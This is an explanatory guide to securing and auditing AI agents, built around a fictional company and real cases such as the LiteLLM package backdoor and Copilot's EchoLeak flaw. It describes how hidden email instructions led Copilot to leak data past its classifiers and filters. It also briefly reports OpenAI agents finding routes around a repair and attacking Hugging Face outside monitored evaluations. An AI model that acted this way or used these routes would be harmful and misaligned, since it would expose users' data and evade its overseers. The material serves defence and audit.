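LiteLLM is open-source software that lets applications call models from many providers through one interface. Some companies use it as their model gateway, where it handles the providers' keys and can log every prompt. On 24 March 2026, somebody published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages.

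According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker seems to have bypassed the project's normal release process and uploaded the packages directly. The malicious code searched for cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its build process that attackers had already compromised. GitLab's public advisory *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) states the Trivy link as fact, but LiteLLM's investigation was still under way.

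It is also uncertain how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. *When security scanners become the weapon*, by the security firm Integrity360, puts the discovery about half an hour after that period ended, at 11:48, when the malware crashed a researcher's computer. LiteLLM itself asks users to check everything they installed until 16:00. Checking the longer period is safer and adds only a few hours of logs to the search.

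Companies that waited for an official advisory about the litellm backdoor learned of it more than five and a half hours after the first upload. The advisory was published at 16:15 UTC, according to *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, a notice sent to a security mailing list (Schaumann, 2026).

A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the components in each application and their versions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) names the LiteLLM package and the two bad versions in a format that software can compare with an inventory automatically. To be useful in a case like this one, the inventory needs more than the components that developers chose themselves:

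- **Indirect components.** LiteLLM warned that agent frameworks and other packages might have installed it without the user asking for it.
- **Past versions.** A server may have run the malware on 24 March and have a clean version today.
- **Credentials.** The team needs to know which secrets the affected program could read.

Suppose Pellworth has 14 AI applications, and three list LiteLLM as a component. A full inventory finds it in four more, which get it through an agent framework. None of the seven has a bad version now, but the build logs show that a test server installed 1.82.8 at 11:05 on 24 March and that an engineer rebuilt the server the next day. An inventory of current software would have missed that installation, even though an attacker probably had the test server's keys.

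Removing the package doesn't secure keys that have already been stolen, so LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the system as compromised and replace it, and to preserve the evidence if they were investigating. They also had to move to a safe version. LiteLLM checked its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 by comparing the published packages with the source code, which can expose this kind of attack because the malicious code was never in the source code. On 30 March it announced version 1.83.0, built in a new release process with isolated environments.

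Users of LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, were not affected because the image pins each component to an exact version. Pinning would also have protected Pellworth's test server. But pinned components don't receive security patches until somebody changes the pin, so a company that pins everything and never updates it stays exposed to vulnerabilities that newer versions fix.

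For AI systems, the inventory should also include models, system prompts, document collections, guard classifiers and tools, with the permissions of each. When Pellworth's team looks up the order tool, it finds that the website's chat assistant and a program for telephone staff also use it. Repairing the tool protects all three systems, while tightening the system prompts would have required three changes and three sets of tests.

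### Severity scores for AI flaws

Security teams rank known vulnerabilities partly by their Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores, which run from 0 to 10 and reflect how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage follows. Flaws in AI systems can be hard to score. One example is EchoLeak, which Aim Security found and named in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. It is listed in the international CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

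An outsider could exploit the flaw by emailing hidden instructions to an employee, who didn't have to click anything. If Copilot later read the email while answering the employee's question, the instructions could make it collect confidential data and include them in a request that reached the attacker.

The flaw's entry in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes two CVSS scores. Microsoft gave it 9.3, which is critical, and the American government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which is high. They agreed that an attacker could act over a network, easily, without an account and without any action by the user. They also agreed that the loss of confidentiality was high. The gap comes from two other judgements, and the CVSS 3.1 formula shows how much each contributes:

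| Assessment | Scope | Loss of integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | Unchanged | None | 7.5 |
| NVD's, with only the scope changed | Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Microsoft | Changed | Low | 9.3 |

"Scope" changes when a flaw in one component harms something under a different component's authority. The boundary between components is usually clear with a web server but less clear with Copilot, which reads an employee's mail and files with that employee's permissions. One assessor can reasonably treat the mail and files as part of Copilot while another treats them as separate systems, so they would put the same flaw in different categories.

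Assessors disagreed again in 2026 about CVE-2026-42824, another Copilot flaw. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) labels it "Critical" but gives it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes, and Files* explains that NVD scored it 7.5 because it judged that the attack needed no user action. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the finders' own account, describes a one-click attack, so Microsoft seems to be right that the user has to act. A company that patches everything above 7.0 first would have treated the flaw as urgent only if it used NVD's score.

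The American cyber security agency CISA adds three judgements to such entries. For EchoLeak, it recorded that there was no known exploitation, that an attack could be automated, and that the technical impact was total. They may be more useful than the score because a team can see at once which of them would change if attackers began to use the flaw.

These ratings don't account for how often an injection works or what a particular company lets its assistant do, so Pellworth has to judge both for its own agent. An email that gets a customer's address in 30% of attempts deserves attention before one that makes the agent write a rude poem in 90%, because the poem gives the attacker nothing.

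### Slow repairs and temporary controls

Pellworth's engineers can change the order tool in two days, but repairs at most companies take far longer. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers data from October 2024 to November 2025 and examines flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Organisations fully remediated only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation had 50% more of them to patch, which probably explains part of the decline.

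Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the 26% figure is based on data from 13,000 organisations and that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so the backlog may have grown since.

Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management software, supplied some of Verizon's data. Writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) reports that 35% of known-exploited flaws were still open 28 days after CISA listed them, up from 27% a year earlier. He also gives a median of nine days from detection to closure, which looks inconsistent with Verizon's 43 days. Abbasi doesn't explain the difference, but the nine days may cover only individual computers that were patched, while full resolution requires an organisation to patch every affected computer. He concludes that companies need automated repairs, which Qualys sells.

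Permissions can take even longer to correct than software. Verizon found that resolving half of the weak passwords and permission errors in suppliers' cloud accounts took almost eight months.

These delays make temporary controls important. If the coffee-machine injection had gone unfixed for 43 days, with ten attempts a day, a 25% success rate and $180 a refund, Pellworth would have lost about $19,000. For the address leak, the team can block any reply that contains an address other than the customer's own until the order tool is ready. This will also block some legitimate replies about presents sent to relatives, so staff have to check blocked replies by hand.

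A temporary control, such as a filter, should have an owner and an end date. Without them, it may stay in place for years, and people may come to think of it as the permanent fix.

### Blocking a phrase or a path

Pellworth could have responded to the coffee-machine email by blocking the phrase "approved by the returns team", but the next attacker would write "the repair desk has agreed". Blocking white text would stop both emails, but not the same message in black text at the end of a long complaint. Each block removes one way of delivering an instruction, but the model can still follow instructions from customers and the refund tool can still pay out.

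According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), when Aim Security began its work, Microsoft already protected Copilot with a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule that limited which web addresses could supply images. Aim Security found a way past each one. It got past the image rule through a Microsoft service that the rule allowed, so a network log might have shown only a connection to Microsoft.

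The repair also took more than one attempt. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft tried a fix in April, and in May it found further problems around the same vulnerability. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers that month, before the flaw became public on 11 June, and said its customers had not been affected. Adir Gruss, Aim's technical head, told Goldman that Microsoft had "tried to block it in multiple paths across the chain" and failed because AI is unpredictable and offers so many ways in. Like David C, he traced the weakness to mixing trusted and untrusted text.

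Similarly, OpenAI's repairs to the package server in July 2026 closed one route, but the company's agents found another within days.

More Copilot flaws followed in 2026. GCVE (2026) lists CVE-2026-42827, published in May, which Microsoft describes as command injection that could disclose information. Microsoft used the same description for CVE-2026-42824 in June. Varonis found that the June flaw combined a prompt-injection weakness with two conventional web bugs. The two flaws suggest that closing individual attack paths leaves others to find in a product that reads both outside content and private files. They are separate from the flaw repaired in 2025, so they don't show that the repair failed.

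Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside text as data. They also recommend basing access on where content came from, so that ordinary code keeps an outsider's email away from confidential files. This restriction would have stopped the EchoLeak attack however the email was worded, but it would also stop Copilot from answering some legitimate questions, such as whether a customer's complaint matches the contract. That would be a loss for many companies, which may explain why suppliers start with filters.

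Filters are still useful as temporary controls and as a source of alerts. But the team should describe the repair accurately on the ticket, as "hidden text removed from emails" rather than "prompt injection fixed".

### Reporting a weakness to its supplier

Pellworth can repair its own order tool, but if the cause lies in a rented model or a bought component, it has to tell the supplier. A useful report includes the product version, the settings, what an attacker could gain and a trace with customers' data removed. For a model, it should also include the number of tries and leaks, because a supplier's engineer who tries the email only a few times may see no leak and close the report.

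People who report a flaw normally give the supplier time to fix it before they publish. Aim waited about five months, which Gruss called very long for a flaw of this kind. He said the problem was new and that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft. In the meantime, customers who didn't know about the flaw couldn't decide to keep outside email away from Copilot. But an early announcement would have helped attackers, and CISA's entry recorded no exploitation by June. Aim was probably right to wait, though a shorter wait would have been better.

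The time between a vulnerability report and a fix varies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a comparable flaw in ChatGPT's research agent. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August.

LiteLLM's case called for the opposite approach. Attackers were already stealing credentials, so every hour of silence would have left more users exposed.

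With a hosted service such as Copilot, the supplier fixes the vulnerability and customers have nothing to install. The CVE entry for EchoLeak has no version numbers, so a company can only use its inventory to check whether it uses Copilot. The advisory still gives the company a reason to search old records, but the company may not have the right ones. In the ShadowLeak attack, the outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the company's EDR might not have recorded it. A customer should ask the supplier which of its own logs would show an attack and how long it keeps them.

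Suppliers also receive more reports than they can handle. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, blames such backlogs for the closure of HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty and the reporting programme at cURL, a widely used data transfer tool. Suppliers are more likely to attend to a report if they can reproduce the vulnerability in ten minutes.

### The 3/n rule for retests

The repaired order tool is fairly easy to check because ordinary code blocks requests for other people's orders. Engineers can read that code and test each way of calling the tool. Checking a repair to a model's behaviour, however, takes repeated trials.

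Suppose Pellworth's provider releases a version trained to resist hidden instructions. The team restores the old order tool in its test system, replays the parcel email 30 times and sees no request for the other order. As with the coffee-machine email, the chance of *n* independent trials without a success is (1 − p)^n, where *p* is the true success rate. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

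(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Approximate bound (3/n) | Exact bound | Successes still possible in 1,000 emails, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 1 |

So 30 clean trials support only the claim that the success rate is below 10%, and it takes 300 to support "below 1%". The 30 trials show that the new model is better, because at the old rate of 14 in 40, the chance of 30 clean trials would be about two in a million. But the success rate could still be several percent, so an attacker who can send 1,000 emails might obtain dozens of addresses.

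Running more trials is cheap here. Each session sends the model about 25,000 tokens over five calls, so at the assumed price of $1 per million tokens, 300 trials cost $7.50 and 3,000 cost $75.

One successful attack in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the attack's success rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The team shouldn't discard that batch and rerun the test until it gets one with no successes, because an attack that works 1% of the time will fail in all 300 trials in about one batch out of 20.

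The calculation also requires independent trials under realistic conditions. If an engineer turns off the model's randomness, 300 runs of the same email may all return the same answer and count as only one trial. The test system needs the same model version, system prompt and tools as the live one, and changing any of them later makes the old result much less informative.

### Attackers who adapt

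A more serious problem is that the 3/n bound applies only to the emails in the test. An attacker who fails can change the wording, the language or where the instruction is hidden, and can learn from each reply what the agent refused.

Suppose one wording in 200 always gets past the new model and the rest never do. The parcel email is one that never does, so it will fail in all 300 trials, and the team will correctly conclude that this email works less than 1% of the time. An attacker who tries 600 randomly chosen wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it successfully every time. A skilled attacker would probably need fewer attempts, because each failure gives some hint of what to try next.

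Testing 300 different wordings is better than testing one wording 300 times. In this example, it would have a 78% chance of revealing the problem. If all 300 failed, the 1% bound would apply to the mixture of wordings the testers drew from, and an attacker may draw from a different one.

Pellworth should therefore also give a tester two days, a full description of the repair and permission to adapt their attacks to it. If the tester finds nothing, the team can report that and the number of attempts, but it can't use the result to estimate how often future attackers will succeed. The limit on the order tool doesn't have this problem, because no wording will make the tool return another customer's order unless its code or the record of who is logged in is wrong.

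### Watching for recurrence

Before closing the ticket, the team checks the inventory to confirm that the website assistant and the telephone program use the repaired tool. The team then removes the temporary address filter, or sets a new end date if somebody wants to keep it.

The order tool should log every refused request for another customer's order. A few refusals a week may come from customers who mistyped a number, while 50 in an hour would suggest that someone is testing new wordings. Engineers save the parcel email and the tester's best attempts and replay them whenever the model, system prompt or tools change. A later update could reopen the weakness, for example if a developer copies the old code into a second order tool.

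Real attacks add to the evidence from the tests. If the traces contain 300 attempts since the repair to obtain other customers' details, and none succeeded, that is more convincing than 300 failed replays because real attackers wrote the attempts. But the team can count only the attempts it detects, and an attack that got past the agent may have got past the detector too.

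## Showing auditors and regulators that controls work

Six months after the refund repairs, an auditor asks Pellworth to show that its controls work. The auditor could mean that the controls exist, that they operated throughout the six months, or that they achieved their purpose, and Pellworth would need different records to show each.

| Claim about the $200 refund limit | Records that support it | Question that remains |
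|---|---|---|
| It exists | The refund code, its current settings and a test in which it blocks a $201 request | Was it also in force last month? |
| It operated throughout the period | Every change to the code and settings; every refund request with the code's verdict; the payment system's own list of refunds | Did it stop dishonest refunds? |
| It achieved its purpose | Results of test attacks; refunds that later proved dishonest; complaints | Which attacks has nobody tested or noticed? |

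Service companies use SOC 2 reports to reassure customers about security. In these reports, accountants already distinguish between whether controls exist and how they operate. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period.

In the coffee-machine attack, the refund limit worked correctly but didn't stop a dishonest refund. An auditor would find a complete log, an unbroken hash chain and a matching payment. To find failures in a complete log, people still have to know what to look for.

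A dashboard is weaker evidence than the log because it shows only the totals that somebody chose to display. On the day of that attack, Pellworth's dashboard could truthfully have read "100% of refunds checked, 0 over the limit". A count of zero injections would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that nobody attacked or that the detector missed every attempt. To judge which is more likely, the auditor needs to know how many planted attacks the detector found.

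The control also includes the analysts who respond to alerts. At 28 alerts a day, Pellworth's analysts handle about 5,000 in six months. The auditor can pick some at random and ask who investigated each one, when, and why they closed it. If nobody can answer, the analysts may not have investigated those alerts, even though the detector raised them.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main logging duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in the Act and AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of listed uses. The duties differ for providers, which develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work.

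- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates in use.
- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
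- **Article 26** gives deployers a similar six-month minimum for logs under their control. They must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report risks and serious incidents, which have their own deadlines.
- **Article 72** requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can tell whether it still complies with the Act. This is post-market monitoring, and it has to follow a written plan.

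Pellworth's customer-service agent answers questions and pays refunds. Neither is a listed use, so these four articles probably don't apply to the agent. But if Pellworth also bought a program to rank job applicants for its warehouse in the Netherlands, that would be an employment use, and Pellworth would be the deployer.

Pellworth's 180-day storage plan would then be slightly too short, because six months is 181 to 184 days. If the program runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may control most of the logs, so its contract with Pellworth should specify how Pellworth can get them.

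If Pellworth built its own ranking program on a rented model, it would be the provider and would have to meet Articles 12, 19 and 72 itself. Pellworth and the model's supplier would then have to agree in writing on the information and technical access Pellworth needs to comply.

For most systems, Article 12 sets out what logs are for but doesn't list the fields they must contain, or require a hash chain or the full text of every input. A provider could therefore have a good argument that its logs comply even if an investigator couldn't use them to explain a prompt injection. Before buying, Pellworth should ask for a sample log and try to reconstruct one applicant's ranking from it.

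### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus doesn't change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

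The postponement names only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 72, on post-market monitoring, is in a later chapter, so it formally took effect in August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so the monitoring duty probably does not apply to any systems yet. The Commission's timetable fits this reading, since it has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. The guidance will include a voluntary template instead of the binding one planned earlier.

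The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If Pellworth's supplier first sold the ranking program in 2026 and doesn't change its design, Pellworth and the supplier may never have to keep the program's logs under the Act. It's unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

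The European Union has also given its AI Office new powers over AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect premises, copy records, demand explanations and order a company to keep all the data the office considers necessary. It can fine companies that disobey. A company ordered to keep data would need a way to stop scheduled deletions quickly, including those it schedules for privacy reasons.

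### The EU code of practice and the Illinois audit

Companies that develop general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act. These duties began in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet them. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Signatories commit to monitoring these models after release to judge whether the risks remain acceptable. They can do this through methods such as user feedback, reporting channels and bug bounties. They also commit to giving independent evaluators access.

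Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must meet the underlying duties whether or not they sign. The Omnibus notes that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law. Providers can still use a code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has judged it adequate.

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires some AI developers to undergo annual outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies,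 whichever is later.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law also sets rules for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. California and New York have similar laws without an audit requirement. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill before the governor signed it, also lists rules on access and on retaining the results.

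Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers all the developer's obligations under the law and includes an assessment of its internal controls. Wilson Sonsini mentions only the requirements for the developer's AI framework, which is its published plan for managing catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring "an independent audit of compliance". Whether an auditor has to look at a developer's incident reports, for example, could depend on which description is right.

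Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a move from documenting processes to showing that they operate as intended. That is useful, but it mostly tests whether developers follow their own frameworks. A developer can follow its framework faithfully even if the framework leaves out something important. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning did not cover the evaluations from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. An audit that checked only whether those monitors worked where OpenAI had installed them could have found nothing wrong.

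Pellworth doesn't develop frontier models, so it wouldn't need an audit no matter how much it earned. It could read the published report on the supplier of its model, but it couldn't sue the supplier under SB 315, because only the state's attorney general can enforce that law.

### Voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires the organisation to set policies, assess risks, run internal audits, hold management reviews and correct problems. Its list of possible controls includes event logs. An outside body can certify that a company meets the standard. Certification is good evidence that somebody is responsible for AI and regularly checks on it, but it doesn't measure how many prompt injections the company detects.

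NIST, which published the incident-response guide by Nelson and colleagues, also has voluntary guidance on AI. Its AI Risk Management Framework has a profile that applies the framework's general advice to generative AI. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A profile helps a company choose and organise its controls. NIST doesn't certify companies against either profile, so a supplier that claims to be "NIST compliant" should be able to name the document, the version and the controls it means.

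A customer can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract. If the EU formally adopts a standard as a harmonised standard under the AI Act, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone does not create that presumption.

### A refund rule that software can check

After the audit begins, Pellworth's managers decide that a person must approve every refund above $100. The compliance team writes the rule so that software can test it: every refund above $100 must follow a valid approval in the same session. An approval is valid if an authorised manager gave it in the approval system, for the same order and at least the same amount, and nobody has used or withdrawn it.

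In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, the rule for each session is:

G (refund above $100 → O valid approval)

G means "at every step", the arrow means "if ... then", and O means "at this step or an earlier one". The formula alone would let one approval cover several refunds, so the software also has to mark each approval as used.

The approval system numbers its records consecutively. In this short log, every approval is for the right order:

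| Time | Session | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | A | Approval 711, $150 | |
| 14:02 | A | Refund, $150 | Pass |
| 14:05 | B | Refund, $38 | Rule does not apply |
| 14:09 | C | Refund, $140 | Violation |
| 14:11 | C | Approval 712, $140 | Too late |
| 14:15 | D | Refund, $120 | Undetermined |
| 14:18 | E | Approval 714, $165 | |
| 14:19 | E | Refund, $165 | Pass |

Session C breaks the rule because the manager approved the refund two minutes after the payment. The software should also cancel approval 712, or the agent could use it to pay the same customer again.

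Session D has no recorded approval, but approval 713 is missing from the log. The system must have issued it between 14:11 and 14:18, so it may have allowed D's refund at 14:15. It came too late for session C, where the refund went out at 14:09. The report should list D separately from passes and violations until someone finds the record or asks the managers. Otherwise, it could hide a violation or blame someone for a storage fault.

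Checking every refund is much better than checking a sample. Suppose Pellworth pays 400 refunds a day above $100, or 36,000 in 90 days, and 36 of them lack approval. An auditor who examines 60 at random has a 94% chance of seeing none of the 36. Software can check all 36,000 in seconds, so the auditor can spend the time on violations and missing records.

### Temporal-rule monitors

A temporal-rule monitor automates this kind of check for rules about the order or timing of events. One method is to rewrite the rule after each event to describe what still has to happen. For example, "No refund above $100 before an approval" leaves nothing more to check once a valid approval arrives, and becomes false if such a refund comes first. Until one of these happens, the result is "not yet decided".

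Some events, such as a warm greeting to a customer, are harder to recognise than a numbered approval. To handle them, *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a language model to label each event and ordinary code to apply the temporal rule to the labels. The system, TRAC, also saves the steps that led to each verdict, and an auditor can inspect them.

The researchers tested it on the actions of AI agents in three simulated environments: delivering parcels by truck, cooking a meal and doing a science experiment. The rules included delivering one package before another, loading a package at most once and never dropping anything. For comparison, they asked language models to find the violations directly, sometimes with examples and sometimes with the correct labels as well.

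Over 40 runs, TRAC achieved the best balance of precision and recall in all three environments. Even with a small model doing the labelling, it beat the largest models working alone. Giving those models the correct labels didn't reliably help, which suggests they had trouble tracking the order of events as well as recognising them.

The comparison favours TRAC somewhat, because the researchers established the correct answers by running TRAC's own temporal checker with perfect labels. If they had mistranslated a rule into logic, TRAC would have lost no marks, but a model that read the English differently would have. The tested models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also old, so current ones may do better.

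The models also made labelling errors. They labelled 98% to 99% of the science events correctly but only 77% to 79% of the delivery events. Pellworth's refund rule avoids this source of error because approvals and payments are already structured records, so the rule can compare their times without a language model.

Alamdari and colleagues also used artificial logs to find out what makes such questions hard. In one test, the model had to judge whether one event occurred after another, with a gap of 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps, and their accuracy dropped almost to chance. The strongest models managed this simple rule but became less accurate with a complex one with 16 acceptable sequences. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20. The models had to answer without tools, so an agent that can write and run a short program might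 avoid the problem.

A monitor can also act before a violation. In another test, TRAC estimated the chance of a violation within the next three steps. It could then choose among several alternative actions, remind the agent of the rule, or hand the step to a model instructed only to follow the rules. At least one of these interventions reduced violations for every combination of model and environment, without a significant loss in task performance.

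Choosing which records a monitor receives takes more care when the monitor can block actions. Ferrando (2026) tested this in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* with a simulated incident-response agent. One monitor checked that the agent had recent approval and a recent backup point before it changed a system, and that its outgoing report was not labeled secret. Another read the report's text and destination. In a second experiment, an approval had to be for the same incident as the report.

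| Monitors and records in use | Unsafe requests carried out | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Approval history only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Report contents only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Both monitors | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Second experiment: both monitors, full records | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Second experiment: incident identifiers removed | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Second experiment: approval records removed | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

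Without incident identifiers, the monitor allowed a report about one incident after approval for another. Pellworth's log has the same weakness if the monitor can check only that some approval came earlier. If the session letters and order details were removed, approval 711 would seem to cover the refund in session C. Without approval records, the monitor blocked both legitimate reports. Pellworth's monitor would likewise block every refund above $100 during a fault in the approval system.

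Ferrando's system, like the recorder from Bindschaedler and colleagues, distinguishes attempted actions from completed ones. This also matters for blocking, because a monitor that stayed in a violation state after one bad request would block every valid refund that followed.

These were small software tests, with scripted actions and rules that Ferrando wrote himself, so they don't measure how often a real agent would break a rule. The monitor also handled only one workflow at a time. It can guarantee that nothing unsafe goes through only if every action passes through it and no other request can come between the check and the action. At Pellworth, an employee who pays a refund directly from the payment system would bypass the check, so Pellworth still needs the nightly comparison of payments and tool calls.

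The monitoring framework itself adds little delay. In a separate timing test, sending a tool call through one very simple monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds. A real monitor would take longer, but Pellworth's refund rule needs only a database lookup.

### Requirements that resist formal statement

A finite log can never show a violation of some rules, such as "Every valid invoice must eventually be paid." An unpaid invoice could always be paid later, so the company has to add a deadline, such as 30 days.

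An agent's intentions can't be observed directly. In their cooking test, Alamdari and colleagues wanted the agent to pick up a knife only if it was going to use it, so they required it to cut something within four steps after picking it up. This rule is easy to check, but it would wrongly flag an agent that had a good reason to wait until the fifth step.

Requirements that use words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" need a person's judgement. Under Article 19 of the AI Act, software can check whether any log disappeared before six months had passed, but somebody has to decide and record what longer period suits the system's purpose. Fairness is also hard to check because it usually depends on outcomes across many people. Alamdari and colleagues leave such quantitative properties to future work.

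A formal rule can also be correct but fail to check what the company cares about. Pellworth wants managers to think about large refunds, but its rule checks only that they approved them. If one manager approves 400 in an hour, at nine seconds each, every refund passes. This is a realistic worry, because Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands when the requests came one after another. Pellworth could record how long each approval took, then have a second manager reconsider a few of the fastest.

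### The evidence table

Pellworth can give its auditor one table that links each requirement to its evidence and shows the gaps. The AI Act rows apply only if the ranking program is new enough to be covered by the Act.

| Requirement | Control | Record | Reviewer | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy: approval before any refund above $100 | Check in the refund code; nightly check of all refunds | Approvals, payments, traces and a list of missing approval numbers | Internal auditor | Managers may approve without reading |
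| Company policy: no refunds based on injected text | Two-stage detector and analysts | Alerts, reasons for closing them and results of planted attacks | Security manager and outside tester | New kinds of attack may go undetected |
| AI Act, Article 12: automatic logging in the ranking program | Supplier's logging function | Sample log and supplier's documentation | Compliance staff | Logs may omit the text needed to explain a ranking |
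| AI Act, Article 26: logs kept for at least six months | Storage that prevents deletion for 190 days | Deletion history and a test retrieval of the oldest log | Compliance staff | Supplier controls some logs |
| AI Act, Article 72: supplier's post-market monitoring | Supplier's monitoring plan; Pellworth's reports of problems | Reports sent and supplier's replies | Supplier's compliance staff | Pellworth reports only the problems it notices |
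| Illinois SB 315: annual audit of the model's developer, if covered | Developer's AI framework | Published audit report | Independent auditor | The audit doesn't test Pellworth's agent |
| ISO/IEC 42001, voluntary | AI management system | Internal audits and management reviews | Certification body | A certificate doesn't measure detection |

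## Reporting an incident on time

A regulator may want a first report within three days of the company learning about an incident, while investigators are still reading traces. An auditor can wait a week for Pellworth's records, but the people writing this report have to rely on what the company has already recorded.

### Four questions

Most incident reports have to answer four questions:

- **When did the organisation become aware?** The alert log shows when a detector raised the alert. The ticket shows when somebody opened it, what they checked and what they concluded. The trace can't answer this question, because it covers the agent's work and not the staff's.
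- **What happened?** The trace shows what the agent read, what it requested and what the software carried out.
- **Whom did it affect?** Tool results list the customers whose data the agent received. The mail log shows which replies left the company, so the number of people whose data reached an outsider may be much smaller.
- **What has the organisation done?** The responders' own notes give the time of each step, such as removing a tool.

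Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires much the same information. A company must describe the breach, give the approximate numbers of people and records affected where possible, name a contact, and explain the likely consequences and its response. If Pellworth had kept only 10% of its sessions and 60 replies had leaked data, it would have about six of them and would have to estimate the rest.

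### The start of the clock

Under the GDPR, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach runs from the time a company becomes "aware" of it. That might be when the detector raises the alert, when an analyst opens it, when the analyst confirms it, or when a lawyer decides that the company has to report the breach. If the alert comes on Friday evening and the lawyer decides on Monday afternoon, almost 72 hours pass between the first of these moments and the last.

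In its *Guidelines 9/2022*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, considers a company aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. It allows a short investigation first. An alert from Pellworth's two-stage detector has a 29% chance of being real, so it probably wouldn't start the reporting period by itself, but the analyst's confirmation would. Waiting for the lawyer is risky because the company already knows what happened by the time the lawyer is deciding what the law requires.

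A company can't gain time by leaving alerts unread, since the board expects it to investigate promptly. If an alert sat in a queue for a week, a regulator could argue that the company should have known on the first day.

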